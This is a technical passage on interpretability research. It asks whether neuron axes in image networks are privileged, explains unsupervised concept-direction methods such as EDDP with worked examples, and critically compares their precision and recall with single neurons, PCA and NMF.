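Brown and colleagues compared networks based on ResNet20, with layers up to 32 times their usual width. On their normalised scale, a score near 1 would mean the two networks had nearly the same neurons in a different order. The score stayed well below 1 and barely changed with width. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. They concluded that the choice of basis matters but that training does not lead to a unique one.

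The neuron axes were more similar between networks that shared early layers. When a second network reused the first two blocks of a trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and learned the rest from new random weights, its later neurons matched those of the first network much better. Part of the variation between networks therefore seems to arise in the early layers and carry through to later ones.

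Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, asked whether two trained networks match better on their original axes than after one of them is rotated. For layers of equal size, their score is the average correlation between paired neurons under the best one-to-one pairing. For layers of unequal size, a neuron's match can be split among several neurons in the other layer.

Rotating one of the networks further from its original axes steadily lowered the score. This happened in early and late layers and for three kinds of pairs: ResNet20s with different starting weights, a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and networks trained on different image sets. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not have changed the score.

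These findings are compatible because two networks can have axes that match better than rotated ones and still be far from identical. Khosla and Williams describe the bases they found as similar but not the same. The comparison with untrained networks is harder to interpret, since a high score between them could come from simple properties of the images that affect many random filters in the same way. Such a score does not show that training leaves the axes arbitrary.

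The first layer of AlexNet gives a more visible example. Many of its 64 filters detect edges at particular angles, as first-layer filters in image networks usually do. After Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the filters, hardly any edge detectors were visible, although the rotated filters spanned the same space.

Shared axes are evidence that something in the task or the architecture favours them, but not that people can interpret them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an axis recurs across independently trained systems from whether it matches a property that people can name. Neither implies the other: a neuron that responded to the same odd mixture of things in every network would be convergent but a poor concept detector. Khosla and Williams remark that they cannot identify a meaning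 for most hidden neurons.

De Varda and colleagues also measured how far a network's axes are from the best possible match with another system's axes. In 12 language models, the average correlation between matched axes was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either. Citing later work by Khosla and others, they report that the original axes of convolutional networks are much closer to this optimum. Even a network that reached the optimum might have neurons that are hard to name, because the optimum is defined only by the match with another system.

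Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The original axes also needed fewer active neurons than rotated ones. This could lead both evolution and training to favour them, regardless of whether humans have words for what the neurons detect.

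### Why training might produce specialised neurons

If certain axes help a network do its task, pushing it away from them should reduce its accuracy. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an additional objective, which was to match the axes of a reference network in a given layer either as closely as possible or as little as possible. At every layer, the networks trained to match the axes were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

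This fits the idea that some axes are better for the task, but another explanation is possible, because the matching score also rises when two layers represent the images in a similar way overall, whatever their axes. Networks in the first group may have benefited from copying useful information from the reference network, while the others had to avoid it. A group trained to match a rotated copy of the reference layer would help separate the two effects.

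Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that a sufficiently hard task can force two networks to share axes. Their main theorem concerns two networks, A and B, whose values before the ReLU are related by a linear map plus a constant, both in one layer and in the next. The proof depends on the bend in ReLU at zero:

1. When a neuron in A crosses zero, its output changes from flat to rising. This puts a crease in the values of A's next layer, provided that the data cross this point and the next layer uses the neuron.
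2. The map from A's next layer to B's can stretch, turn or shift the values, but it can't smooth out a crease. B must therefore have a crease for the same inputs.
3. B can only have a crease where one of its own neurons crosses zero. So B has a neuron that crosses zero for the same inputs as the neuron in A, and the two are the same up to scale.

The number of axes that must match depends on the task. Let m be the smallest number of neurons that any network of this architecture can use in the layer and still reach a given accuracy, and let d be the number of neurons A has there. Then at least a fraction m/d of A's axes have a counterpart in B. If the layer had 512 neurons and the task required at least 384 of them, three quarters of the axes would have to match.

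Nobody knows m for a standard image classifier. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, but they have not measured it. Widening a layer without making the task harder would lower m/d, so the theorem is consistent with the poor matches Brown and colleagues found in very wide networks.

The theorem also assumes that a linear map relates the two networks in both layers. Yamins and Nayebi derive this from agreement at the final layer alone, but only for networks that have no redundant neurons and whose weights lie outside an exceptional set. That set has zero volume, but trained weights are not uniformly distributed and could in principle be concentrated there. Yamins and Nayebi prove the results for plain layers with ReLU or a smooth version of it, and expect the same ideas to apply to convolutional networks.

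Matching axes still need not correspond to separate concepts. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied this more directly, but only in fully connected networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. Their inputs form clusters, and within each cluster the correct output depends on the input's position along a direction v specific to that cluster. A neuron with weights w is specialised to a cluster with centre μ if its score is at least 0.9:

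S = √((w·μ)² + (w·v)²) / |w|

Here μ and v are perpendicular and have length 1. The score is 1 when the neuron's weights use only those two directions, one to recognise the cluster and the other to predict the output within it.

The networks received no cluster labels, but many of their neurons specialised. Abedsoltan and colleagues checked whether each specialised neuron got more than half of its total squared activation from its own cluster. The table gives results for ReLU and for GELU, a smoother function with a similar shape. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it.

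| Data | Function | Specialised, of active neurons | Mostly active on own cluster, of specialised neurons | Both, of active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters, perpendicular centres | ReLU | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| 25 clusters, perpendicular centres | GELU | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| 50 clusters, centres at other angles | ReLU | 22% | 99.5% | 22% |
| 50 clusters, centres at other angles | GELU | 75% | 65% | 49% |

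A neuron whose weights point towards one cluster can still be active on many others, for example if its threshold is low. In the GELU network with 25 clusters, more than half of the neurons specialised in this way got most of their activation from other clusters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons specialise early in training in a simplified version of this problem. When the starting weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron's weights then turn towards a direction in which its output correlates strongly with the correct answer. In their setting, each stable direction belongs to a single cluster. Weights can be balanced between clusters, but almost any small difference moves them towards one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a particular cubic relation between input and output, and does not cover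 convolutional layers, deeper networks or natural images.

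## Directional clusterings learned from activations

Even if training favours the neuron axes, other directions in the same layer may match concepts better. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of patches that people have labelled "car", for example, from all others. The classifier's weights and threshold form a concept detector for cars. This method needs labelled pixels for every concept, so it can't find concepts that nobody thought to label. Graziani (2023) argues that methods without predefined concepts are not biased towards the user's expectations and can draw attention to patterns that an analysis would otherwise miss. However, these methods need another criterion for choosing directions.

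### Few concepts per patch

In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues proposed using the fact that an image patch belongs to only a few concepts. Suppose there are five good detectors, for car, plane, sky, red and white. A patch on the door of a red car activates only "car" and "red", because car, plane and sky exclude one another, and so do red and white. With hundreds of detectors, nearly all of them should be inactive for any one patch.

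The method searches for detectors whose outputs are sparse (few are positive) and nearly binary (close to 0 or 1), in the hope that these detectors will match concepts. They may not, because detectors that divided the car patches arbitrarily into ten groups could give equally sparse outputs. Researchers therefore have to check the learned detectors against labels that were not used in the search.

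For a patch embedding x, the answers of I detectors are

y = σ(Wᵀx − b)

Here W is a matrix with one column w_i per detector, b is the list of thresholds, and σ is the sigmoid, applied to each entry. Detector i fires on a patch when y_i is above one half, and the patches it fires on form a cluster. The whole set of detectors is a *directional clustering*. Unlike in many other kinds of clustering, a patch can belong to several clusters, as the car door does, or to none.

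### Four losses

An optimiser learns W and b by repeatedly adjusting them to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the answers are from the desired pattern. The network's own weights stay fixed. The 2023 method adds up four losses because each one alone has an easy but useless solution.

The *sparsity loss* first rescales a patch's answers so that they add up to 1, and then takes their entropy, which is low when one answer dominates:

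q_i = y_i / (y_1 + … + y_I)

L_sparsity = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i

The rescaling hides how large the answers were to begin with, so this loss can be low even if no detector fires. The *maximum activation loss* therefore uses the original answers inside the logarithm:

L_activation = −Σ_i q_i log₂ y_i

Both losses are averages over all patches. For a single patch and three detectors, they work out as follows:

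| Answers | Detectors that fire | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (0.90, 0.90, 0.05) | 2 | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| (0.18, 0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.57 | 2.89 |

The sparsity loss is higher when two detectors fire. It is the same for the first and third rows, even though all the outputs in the third are five times smaller. The maximum activation loss differs between these two rows.

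A single detector that fired on every patch, with all the others inactive, would satisfy both of these losses. The *inactive classifier loss* prevents this by setting a minimum share ν of patches for each cluster:

L_inactive = average over i of (1/ν) · max(0, ν − mean of y_i^γ)

The exponent γ is greater than 1 to reduce the weight of uncertain answers. With γ = 2.5, an answer of 0.5 counts as 0.18. The loss is 1 for a detector that never fires and 0 for one whose cluster reaches the minimum size. When Doumanoglou and colleagues left out this loss, the learned detectors overlapped with labelled concepts much less than the neurons did.

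Detectors could also produce nearly binary outputs just by making the sigmoid steeper. If w_i·x is 0.1 above the threshold, the sigmoid gives 0.52. Multiplying both w_i and b_i by 100 raises this above 0.999, although the boundary does not move. The *maximum margin loss* discourages this by penalising the length of w_i. A detector can then produce nearly binary outputs only if most patches are far enough from its boundary.

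### A learned rotation

The 2023 method also requires the directions w_i to be perpendicular to one another. With as many detectors as neurons, the result is a rotation of the neuron axes. The search starts from the single-neuron baseline, w_i = e_i, and makes 300 passes over the Broden images without using their labels. The directions move away from the baseline only as far as this lowers the losses.

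Whether the directions for two concepts should be at right angles depends on how the concepts are related. "Car" and "red" are independent, since a car can have any colour. If their detectors' directions were less than 90 degrees apart, moving an embedding towards "car" would also move it towards "red".

An angle above 90 degrees would make more sense for concepts that exclude one another, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. But a large set of directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart. The squared length of the sum of I unit vectors is I plus the sum of the inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors. It can't be negative, so the average inner product must be at least −1/(I − 1). Three vectors can therefore all be 120 degrees apart, but 512 vectors can all be at most 90.1 degrees apart. Doumanoglou and colleagues reached the same conclusion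 numerically and treated perpendicular directions as a good approximation for mutually exclusive concepts. They acknowledged that this approximation does not cover concepts that occur together, such as a car and its wheels.

They also measured the angles between 660 directions that a supervised method had learned for ResNet18. The average was 86 degrees, which they took as support for their constraint. This is weak evidence, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The smallest angle was about 45 degrees, so at least some concept directions were far from perpendicular. The three detectors in the two-channel example would also violate the constraint, since those for A and B point in opposite directions.

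### Adding the network's predictions

The four losses depend only on how the embeddings are distributed, so they could favour a direction that separates patches neatly but that the later layers hardly use. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a fifth loss that uses the network's predictions.

Their example is an image that the network classifies as a park because it contains people, trees and benches. If the detectors have found the directions for these concepts, removing all of them from the embeddings should leave the network unsure what the image shows. The procedure has three steps:

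1. For each patch, find the detectors that fire, and measure how far the embedding lies beyond each one's boundary, d_i = w_i·x − b_i.
2. Move the embedding back by d_i along each of these directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, each move leaves the other detectors' values unchanged.
3. Feed the altered embeddings to the rest of the network, and reward high entropy in the predicted class probabilities.

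If the network is still confident after this, it must be relying on something the detectors have missed. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens suggest that the loss could also reveal concepts people have no name for, or show that a network relies on accidental correlations, but they leave both uses for future work.

The method learns directions without labels, but Doumanoglou and colleagues used labels to choose the weights of its losses. For ResNet18 and VGG16, they ran an automatic search that scored each setting with Broden's labels. They then reused the ResNet18 weights for ResNet50, where the method still found directions that matched more concepts than the neurons did. This suggests that the weights can work for other networks to some extent, which matters because most users will have no labels to tune them with.

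### Encoding and decoding directions

The 2025 method, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), gives each concept two directions. The *decoding direction* is the w_i of the concept detector, and it reads how much of the concept an embedding contains. The *encoding direction* s_i is the one in which the embedding moves when there is more of the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues model each embedding as

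x = α_1 s_1 + … + α_I s_I + distractors + c

where α_i is the amount of concept i, the distractors are variation unrelated to any concept, and c is a constant.

The two directions differ whenever encoding directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a two-channel layer encodes "car" along (1, 0) and "red" along (0.6, 0.8), with no distractors or constant. A patch with 2 units of car and 3 units of red has the embedding (3.8, 2.4). The table shows what different directions read from it:

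| Direction | Calculation | Result | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding direction of car, (1, 0) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Decoding direction of car, (1, −0.75) | 3.8 − 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoding direction of red, (0, 1.25) | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

Reading along car's encoding direction gives too high a value, because red also contributes to the first channel. Car's decoding direction removes that contribution because it is perpendicular to red's encoding direction.

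The two decoding directions are 127 degrees apart, yet they can be used to detect two independent concepts without error. The argument for perpendicular detectors was wrong because each decoding direction has to be perpendicular to the *encoding* directions of the other concepts, not their decoding directions. EDDP therefore drops the requirement that the detectors be perpendicular to one another.

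The distinction between decoding and encoding directions applies to single neurons too. Neuron i's decoding direction is its own axis, e_i. But increasing the presence of its concept in the image usually changes many other channels as well, so its encoding direction can be quite different from e_i.

EDDP estimates an encoding direction from the detector's values z_i = w_i·x. The estimate is called a *signal vector*:

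ŝ_i = cov(x, z_i) / var(z_i)

This measures how much each channel changes, on average, when z_i rises by one. If z_i tracks α_i and the amount of concept i varies independently of everything else, the covariance of x with z_i is var(α_i) times s_i, so dividing by that variance leaves s_i.

Concepts are often not independent, however. A patch with a lot of car tends to contain little tree, so the estimate for "car" would include a negative amount of the tree direction. EDDP reduces this problem by using only the patches on which the detector fires. It assumes that the amounts of the different concepts vary independently within the car patches. This assumption may fail, for example if patches with less car contain more road.

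Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the signal vectors on artificial embeddings with three concepts in eight dimensions. EDDP recovered the encoding directions almost exactly, but the data were constructed to follow the model above.

For real networks, images of a concept were gradually altered to increase the detector's value, and the movement of their embeddings was recorded. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the signal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement, an angle of less than 46 degrees. Random directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the signal vectors capture much of the movement. The test covered 100 randomly chosen detectors per network, all with an IoU above 0.04. The result may not hold for detectors that match no labelled concept.

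### Uncertainty region alignment

EDDP also replaces the 2024 loss, which removed the concepts present in a patch but did not account for absent ones. A missing concept can also be evidence, since a room without a bed is less likely to be a bedroom. The new loss, *uncertainty region alignment*, therefore moves each embedding to a point x′ on the boundary of every detector, where w_i·x′ = b_i for all i. At such a point, the detectors give no clear evidence for or against any concept. As before, the loss rewards high entropy in the network's predictions.

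The underlying hypothesis, which is plausible, is that a network is uncertain when the concept evidence is ambiguous. But a network may also be uncertain about embeddings because they are unlike any that occurred in training.

There are two ways to reach the boundaries. In the formulas, Ŝ is the matrix of signal vectors, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the ordinary matrix inverse to matrices that don't have one:

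- The unconstrained shift takes the shortest route: x′ = x − (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b).
- The constrained shift moves only along signal vectors: x′ = x − Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b).

Suppose the car example has only the car detector, with a threshold of 1. The patch (3.8, 2.4) has a car value of 2, so it must lose 1 unit of car to reach the threshold. The shortest route ends at (3.16, 2.88) and raises red from 3 to 3.6. The constrained shift ends at (2.8, 2.4) and leaves red at 3, so it comes closer to removing some car and changing nothing else.

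This difference disappears when there are as many detectors as neurons and W and Ŝ are both invertible, because the boundaries then meet at a single point and the two formulas become the same. Any difference between the methods would then have to come from other parts of the training. In practice, Doumanoglou and colleagues move each embedding only a random 10% to 50% of the way, which they found works better.

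EDDP has two variants, one for each shift. **EDDP-U** uses the unconstrained shift and calculates the signal vectors after training. **EDDP-C** uses the constrained shift, learns the detectors and signal vectors together, and adds a loss that pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the signal vectors of the other concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues intend EDDP-U to favour interpretability and EDDP-C to balance interpretability with influence on the predictions.

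### How EDDP trains its detectors

The first stage of training is much like the 2024 method, which starts from the neuron axes and keeps the directions perpendicular, but it uses the new unconstrained alignment loss. The second stage no longer requires the directions to be perpendicular. To keep the clusters meaningful without this constraint, the sparsity loss gives more weight to patches that belong to many clusters, and another loss penalises clusters that grow too large. For EDDP-C, a later stage adds the signal vectors.

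Some of the losses conflict. For example, a wide margin makes confident answers harder to reach. The earlier methods balanced such losses by giving each a weight. EDDP minimises only the sparsity and alignment losses and sets a target for each of the others, such as 0.8 or less for the maximum activation loss. Targets are easier to interpret than weights because they directly describe the clusters a researcher wants.

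### PCA, NMF and k-means

Older methods also find directions without labels, but most of them aim to summarise the embeddings instead of producing sparse answers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It works well on the two-channel layer with concepts A, B and C, where it finds the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1), which isolate A and C.

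In a real layer, however, high variance is a poor indicator of a concept. A concept that adds 10 units to an embedding but appears in only one patch out of 1,000 contributes a variance of about 0.1. A vague pattern that adds 1 unit to half of the patches contributes 0.25, so PCA would favour the vague pattern. PCA also requires its directions to be perpendicular.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates every embedding as a weighted sum of I factors:

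x ≈ h_1 v_1 + … + h_I v_I

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires all entries of the factors v_i and all the weights h_i to be zero or positive. It can therefore only add parts together, and it can't handle layers with negative activations. NMF also doesn't supply a decoding direction, so the weight h_i serves as the detector's value.

With as many factors as neurons, NMF has an easy perfect solution, which is to use the neuron axes as factors and the channel values as weights:

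x = x_1 e_1 + … + x_D e_D

The approximation error is zero, and after a ReLU no channel value is negative. Doumanoglou and colleagues say that NMF then trivially returns the neurons, but they do not prove it, and other solutions can also have zero error. In the two-channel layer, for example, the factors (3, 1) and (1, 3) also work, since C is 0.75 times their sum.

The neurons are the only perfect solution if, for each neuron, some patch activates it alone. That patch's embedding lies on the neuron's axis. Positive contributions can't cancel, so every factor that contributes to the embedding must lie on the same axis. With D axes and D factors, each factor must then be one of the axes, up to scale. Real layers may meet this condition only approximately.

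Cosine k-means divides the patches into k groups by the angles between their embeddings. It starts with k centres, assigns each patch to the centre with the highest cosine similarity, replaces each centre with the average direction of its patches, and repeats the last two steps. Each patch belongs to exactly one group, so a red car can't belong to both "car" and "red" unless "red car" has a group of its own. After a ReLU, the centres have no negative entries, so they can't match a decoding direction such as (1, −0.75). Doumanoglou and colleagues rule out k-means for their artificial data on similar grounds and do not test it on real networks.

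### The design of the 2025 comparison

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared EDDP-U and EDDP-C with neurons, PCA and NMF in the last convolutional layer of five networks:

| Network | Trained on | Neurons (D) | Numbers of clusters | Concept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Places365 (scenes) | 512 | 384, 448, 512 | Broden |
| VGG16 | ImageNet (mostly objects) | 512 | 384, 448, 512 | Broden |
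| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 1,280 | 960, 1,120, 1,280 | Broden |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,536, 1,792, 2,048 | Broden |
| ResNet50 | Moments in Time (actions in videos) | 2,048 | 1,536, 1,792, 2,048 | Broden-Action |

Broden-Action adds 23,000 images and 210 action labels to Broden. The number of clusters is 3D/4, 7D/8 or D. The neurons are included only when there are D clusters, where they are also used in place of NMF. EfficientNet has no NMF results because its activations can be negative.

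The learned methods use the concept images without their labels. Network Dissection then names every detector, including the neurons, based on the training part of the image set. The segmentation scores come from a separate validation part, so a detector can't score high just because its name happened to fit the training images.

Each neuron and each NMF factor counts as active on the top 0.5% of its values, whereas EDDP learns a threshold for each detector. Broden yields about 3.1 million patches in ResNet18, so the 0.5% rule selects roughly 15,000 patches for every neuron. EDDP's clusters can range from 400 to 50,000 patches.

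EDDP's learned thresholds give it an advantage unrelated to its directions. If a concept appears in 0.1% of patches and a neuron fires on 0.5% of them, at least four out of five of its detections will be wrong, even if it ranks every patch with the concept above all the others. A learned threshold could avoid those errors. To separate the effect of the directions from that of the thresholds, the comparison would need neurons with learned thresholds.

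The stated threshold for PCA is the top 20% of values, following Graziani. At that threshold, an average ResNet18 patch would belong to about 102 of 512 clusters. The reported average is 10, which would fit a threshold near the top 2%, so it is unclear which threshold produced the PCA results.

### Limits of the design

The comparison also favours EDDP because its directions are fitted to Broden images, the same kind of images used for scoring. The neurons' directions come from the network's original training, and Broden affects only their thresholds. Fitting EDDP's directions to unrelated photographs would show how much of any gain depends on the similarity between the fitting and scoring images.

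Broden's labels may also have had a small indirect effect. EDDP weights its sparsity and alignment losses at 2.6 and 0.25, the same values that the 2024 label-based search produced for the corresponding losses in ResNet18. The allowed cluster sizes also come from statistics of the concept image sets. Neither setting contains information about where a particular concept lies, so the effect is probably much smaller than that of the thresholds.

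PCA and NMF are simpler here than in earlier work on concept discovery. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, for example, decomposed the activations as one part of a larger method in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*. Such methods usually analyse one image class at a time, and some use the network's gradients to rank the directions. The comparison leaves out these steps because its aim is to find concepts across all classes. NMF was also fitted to activation maps averaged down to a 2 by 2 grid, which mixes neighbouring patches and may blur small concepts.

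The baselines do not include a random rotation. Bau and colleagues had already found that random rotations match fewer concepts than neurons, but they used AlexNet and fixed thresholds. A random rotation with learned thresholds would show how well a method can do without searching for directions.

The reported spreads describe differences between detectors within one clustering, not between repeated training runs. A small gap between two methods could therefore be due to chance variation between runs.

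All five networks are convolutional, and the comparison covers only their last convolutional layer, where concepts are usually easiest to separate with a flat boundary. Results could differ in earlier layers or in vision transformers, which process images as patches. The comparison also omits sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each embedding from a few active features and typically have more features than the layer has neurons. EDDP could also learn more detectors than there are neurons, but Doumanoglou and colleagues did not test this.

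## Precision of neurons and of learned directions

A detector's precision is the share of the patches it fires on that contain its concept. If a neuron is named after a concept, its precision is the chance that the name is right when the neuron fires. Precision depends on the detector's threshold as well as its direction, which complicates comparing neurons with learned directions.

### Scores for a single detector

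Suppose that 20 patches out of 1,000 show a lamp, and that a lamp detector fires on 10 patches:

| | Lamp | No lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Detector doesn't fire | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the number of correct firings divided by all firings, here 8/10, or 0.8. *Recall* is the number of correct firings divided by all patches with the concept, here 8/20, or 0.4. Accuracy over all 1,000 patches would be a poor measure, because a detector that never fired would be right on 98% of them.

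The *F1 score* combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.53. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't get a high F1 by firing only on a few easy patches. For a single detector, F1 gives the same information as IoU, since IoU = F1/(2 − F1). Oikarinen and colleagues list F1 among the measures researchers have used to evaluate neuron labels, but both studies they list for it concern language models.

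If a lower threshold made the lamp detector fire on 40 patches, 16 of them with lamps, its precision would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its recall would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the direction would be the same.

*Average precision* (AP) does not require a threshold. It ranks all patches from highest to lowest by the detector's value w·x, calculates the precision among the patches down to each one that contains the concept, and takes the mean of these precisions. For example, if there were only three lamp patches, ranked 1st, 2nd and 5th, the precisions would be 1, 1 and 3/5, and the AP would be 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the concept's share of all patches.

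### Precision among the top images

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured precision on only the 60 images with the highest activations, so a neuron could score well despite many misses or false alarms on images with lower activations.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for units that detect a single class of object. One unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet seemed to be an almost perfect butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the image set contained 1,241 butterfly images, so a threshold that selected only those 60 images would miss 95% of the butterflies.

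Lowering the threshold makes the unit fire on more butterflies, but also on more other images. Gale and colleagues also used the threshold that maximises *informedness*, the share of butterflies the unit fires on minus the share of other images it fires on. At this threshold, more than 99% of the images the unit fired on were not butterflies.

Even a quite selective unit can have low precision, because any one class is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of equal size, and a unit fires on 95% of butterflies and 10% of all other images. Its informedness is 0.85. For every 100 butterflies there are 99,900 other images, so the unit fires on 95 butterflies and 9,990 other images, and its precision is below 1%. An image that makes the unit fire is still about nine times as likely as a random image to be a butterfly, which could be useful to later layers that combine many units.

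Gale and colleagues found that units in other networks also had low recall or many false alarms, including units that earlier researchers had called object detectors. Several units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors had a precision below 0.6 even among their top 100 images. They concluded that networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

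The conclusion is reasonable if a detector has to recognise a class on its own with few errors. However, each test image had only one label, so a bus detector's response to a street scene containing a bus could count as a false alarm if the image was labelled as something else. Patch labels largely avoid this problem. The study also examined only single units, so it did not test whether other directions in the same layers would do better.

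### Neurons and EDDP-U in five networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured precision over all the patches on which a detector fires. For a neuron, these are the top 0.5% of patches. This is a much harder test than using 60 images, but it still leaves out the lower activations.

The table compares neurons with EDDP-U, the variant meant to favour interpretability, when there are as many clusters as neurons. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over all detectors.

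| Network | Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Neurons | 0.69 ± 0.18 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.17 |
| | EDDP-U | 0.82 ± 0.22 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.19 | 0.51 ± 0.21 |
| EfficientNet | Neurons | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| | EDDP-U | 0.74 ± 0.21 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.27 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.17 |
| Inception-v3 | Neurons | 0.58 ± 0.17 | 0.17 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.17 |
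| | EDDP-U | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.31 ± 0.29 | 0.40 ± 0.29 | 0.54 ± 0.28 |
| VGG16 | Neurons | 0.58 ± 0.16 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| | EDDP-U | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.11 |
| ResNet50 | Neurons | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.12 |
| | EDDP-U | 0.72 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.16 |

EDDP-U has higher mean precision than single neurons in every network. In Inception-v3, where the gap is largest, 42% of an average neuron's firings are wrong, compared with 15% for an average EDDP-U detector. Recall is low for both, and on average the detectors miss between 69% and 86% of the patches that contain their concept.

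The standard deviations are large compared with most of the gaps between mean scores, so many individual neurons are more precise than many learned detectors. If the ResNet18 scores followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen neuron would be more precise than a randomly chosen EDDP-U detector about a third of the time.

In VGG16, the precision gap is only 0.03. If the 512 detectors of each kind were independent, the standard error would be about 0.01, and the gap would be more than noise. But many of the detectors share a concept, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 448 clusters, EDDP-U's precision was 0.59, slightly below NMF's 0.62.

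The gap may be small partly because the two methods' detectors received different kinds of label. In VGG16, Network Dissection named 267 of EDDP-U's 377 detectors with an IoU above 0.04 after parts of objects, using only 14 part names. It named 48 of the 312 neurons above that threshold after parts, and most of the others after whole objects. Parts are small, so a detector named "head" makes an error whenever it fires on the neck. EDDP-U could therefore lose precision on VGG16 even if its detectors respond consistently. A measure that uses no labels separates the two methods more clearly on that network.

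Scene labels make ResNet18's scores hard to compare with those of other networks. ResNet18 learned to classify scenes, and 269 of its 414 labelled neurons have scene labels, as do 236 of EDDP-U's 407 labelled detectors. Broden's scene labels cover whole images, so every patch of a bedroom image counts as "bedroom", even bare wall. A detector that fires only on beds can therefore have high precision for "bedroom", but its recall will be low because it does not fire on the rest of the room.

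### How much the thresholds explain

Let q be the share of all patches on which a detector fires, and f the share that contain its concept. The correct firings are a share precision × q of all patches. They are also a share recall × f, so

recall = precision × q/f

In the lamp example, q is 0.01 and f is 0.02, so recall is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Precision can't exceed 1, so recall can't exceed q/f. If the concept covers more patches than the detector fires on, IoU can't exceed q/f either, because the overlap is at most q and the union is at least f.

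If a concept appears in 2% of patches, a neuron that fires on 0.5% of patches can fire on at most a quarter of the concept's patches, however good its direction is. This limit partly explains the low recall of neurons.

Doumanoglou and colleagues do not report q, but its average can be estimated from their *redundancy* score, the mean number of detectors that fire on a patch. Dividing redundancy by the number of detectors gives the average share of patches on which each one fires. The 0.5% rule also predicts the neurons' redundancy, since D neurons that each fire on 0.5% of patches produce an average of 0.005 × D firings per patch. In the table below, the redundancy scores are the published ones, and the predicted values and firing shares are calculated as described here.

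| Network | Predicted redundancy, neurons | Redundancy, neurons | Redundancy, EDDP-U | Firing share, neurons | Firing share, EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.6 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| EfficientNet | 6.4 | 5.44 | 1.65 | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| Inception-v3 | 10.2 | 10.29 | 2.36 | 0.50% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 2.6 | 2.12 | 1.43 | 0.41% | 0.28% |
| ResNet50 | 10.2 | 11.18 | 3.15 | 0.55% | 0.15% |

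For neurons, the redundancy score mostly reflects the selection rule and the size of the layer, although the comparison treats low redundancy as a sign of a good clustering. The score is close to the value expected from the selection rule, especially in the larger layers. Selecting the top 0.25% instead would roughly halve the score without changing any neuron.

*Coverage*, the share of patches on which at least one detector fires, depends more on which directions are used. It is between 49% and 63% for neurons and about 85% for EDDP-U. ResNet18's neurons cover 49% of patches, whereas a redundancy of 1.79 would give a coverage of about 83% if they fired independently of one another. The coverage is lower because the neurons tend to fire on the same patches. A patch that activates any neuron activates an average of 3.7 in ResNet18 and 22 in ResNet50. For EDDP-U's directions, the averages are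 1.5 in ResNet18 and 3.7 in ResNet50.

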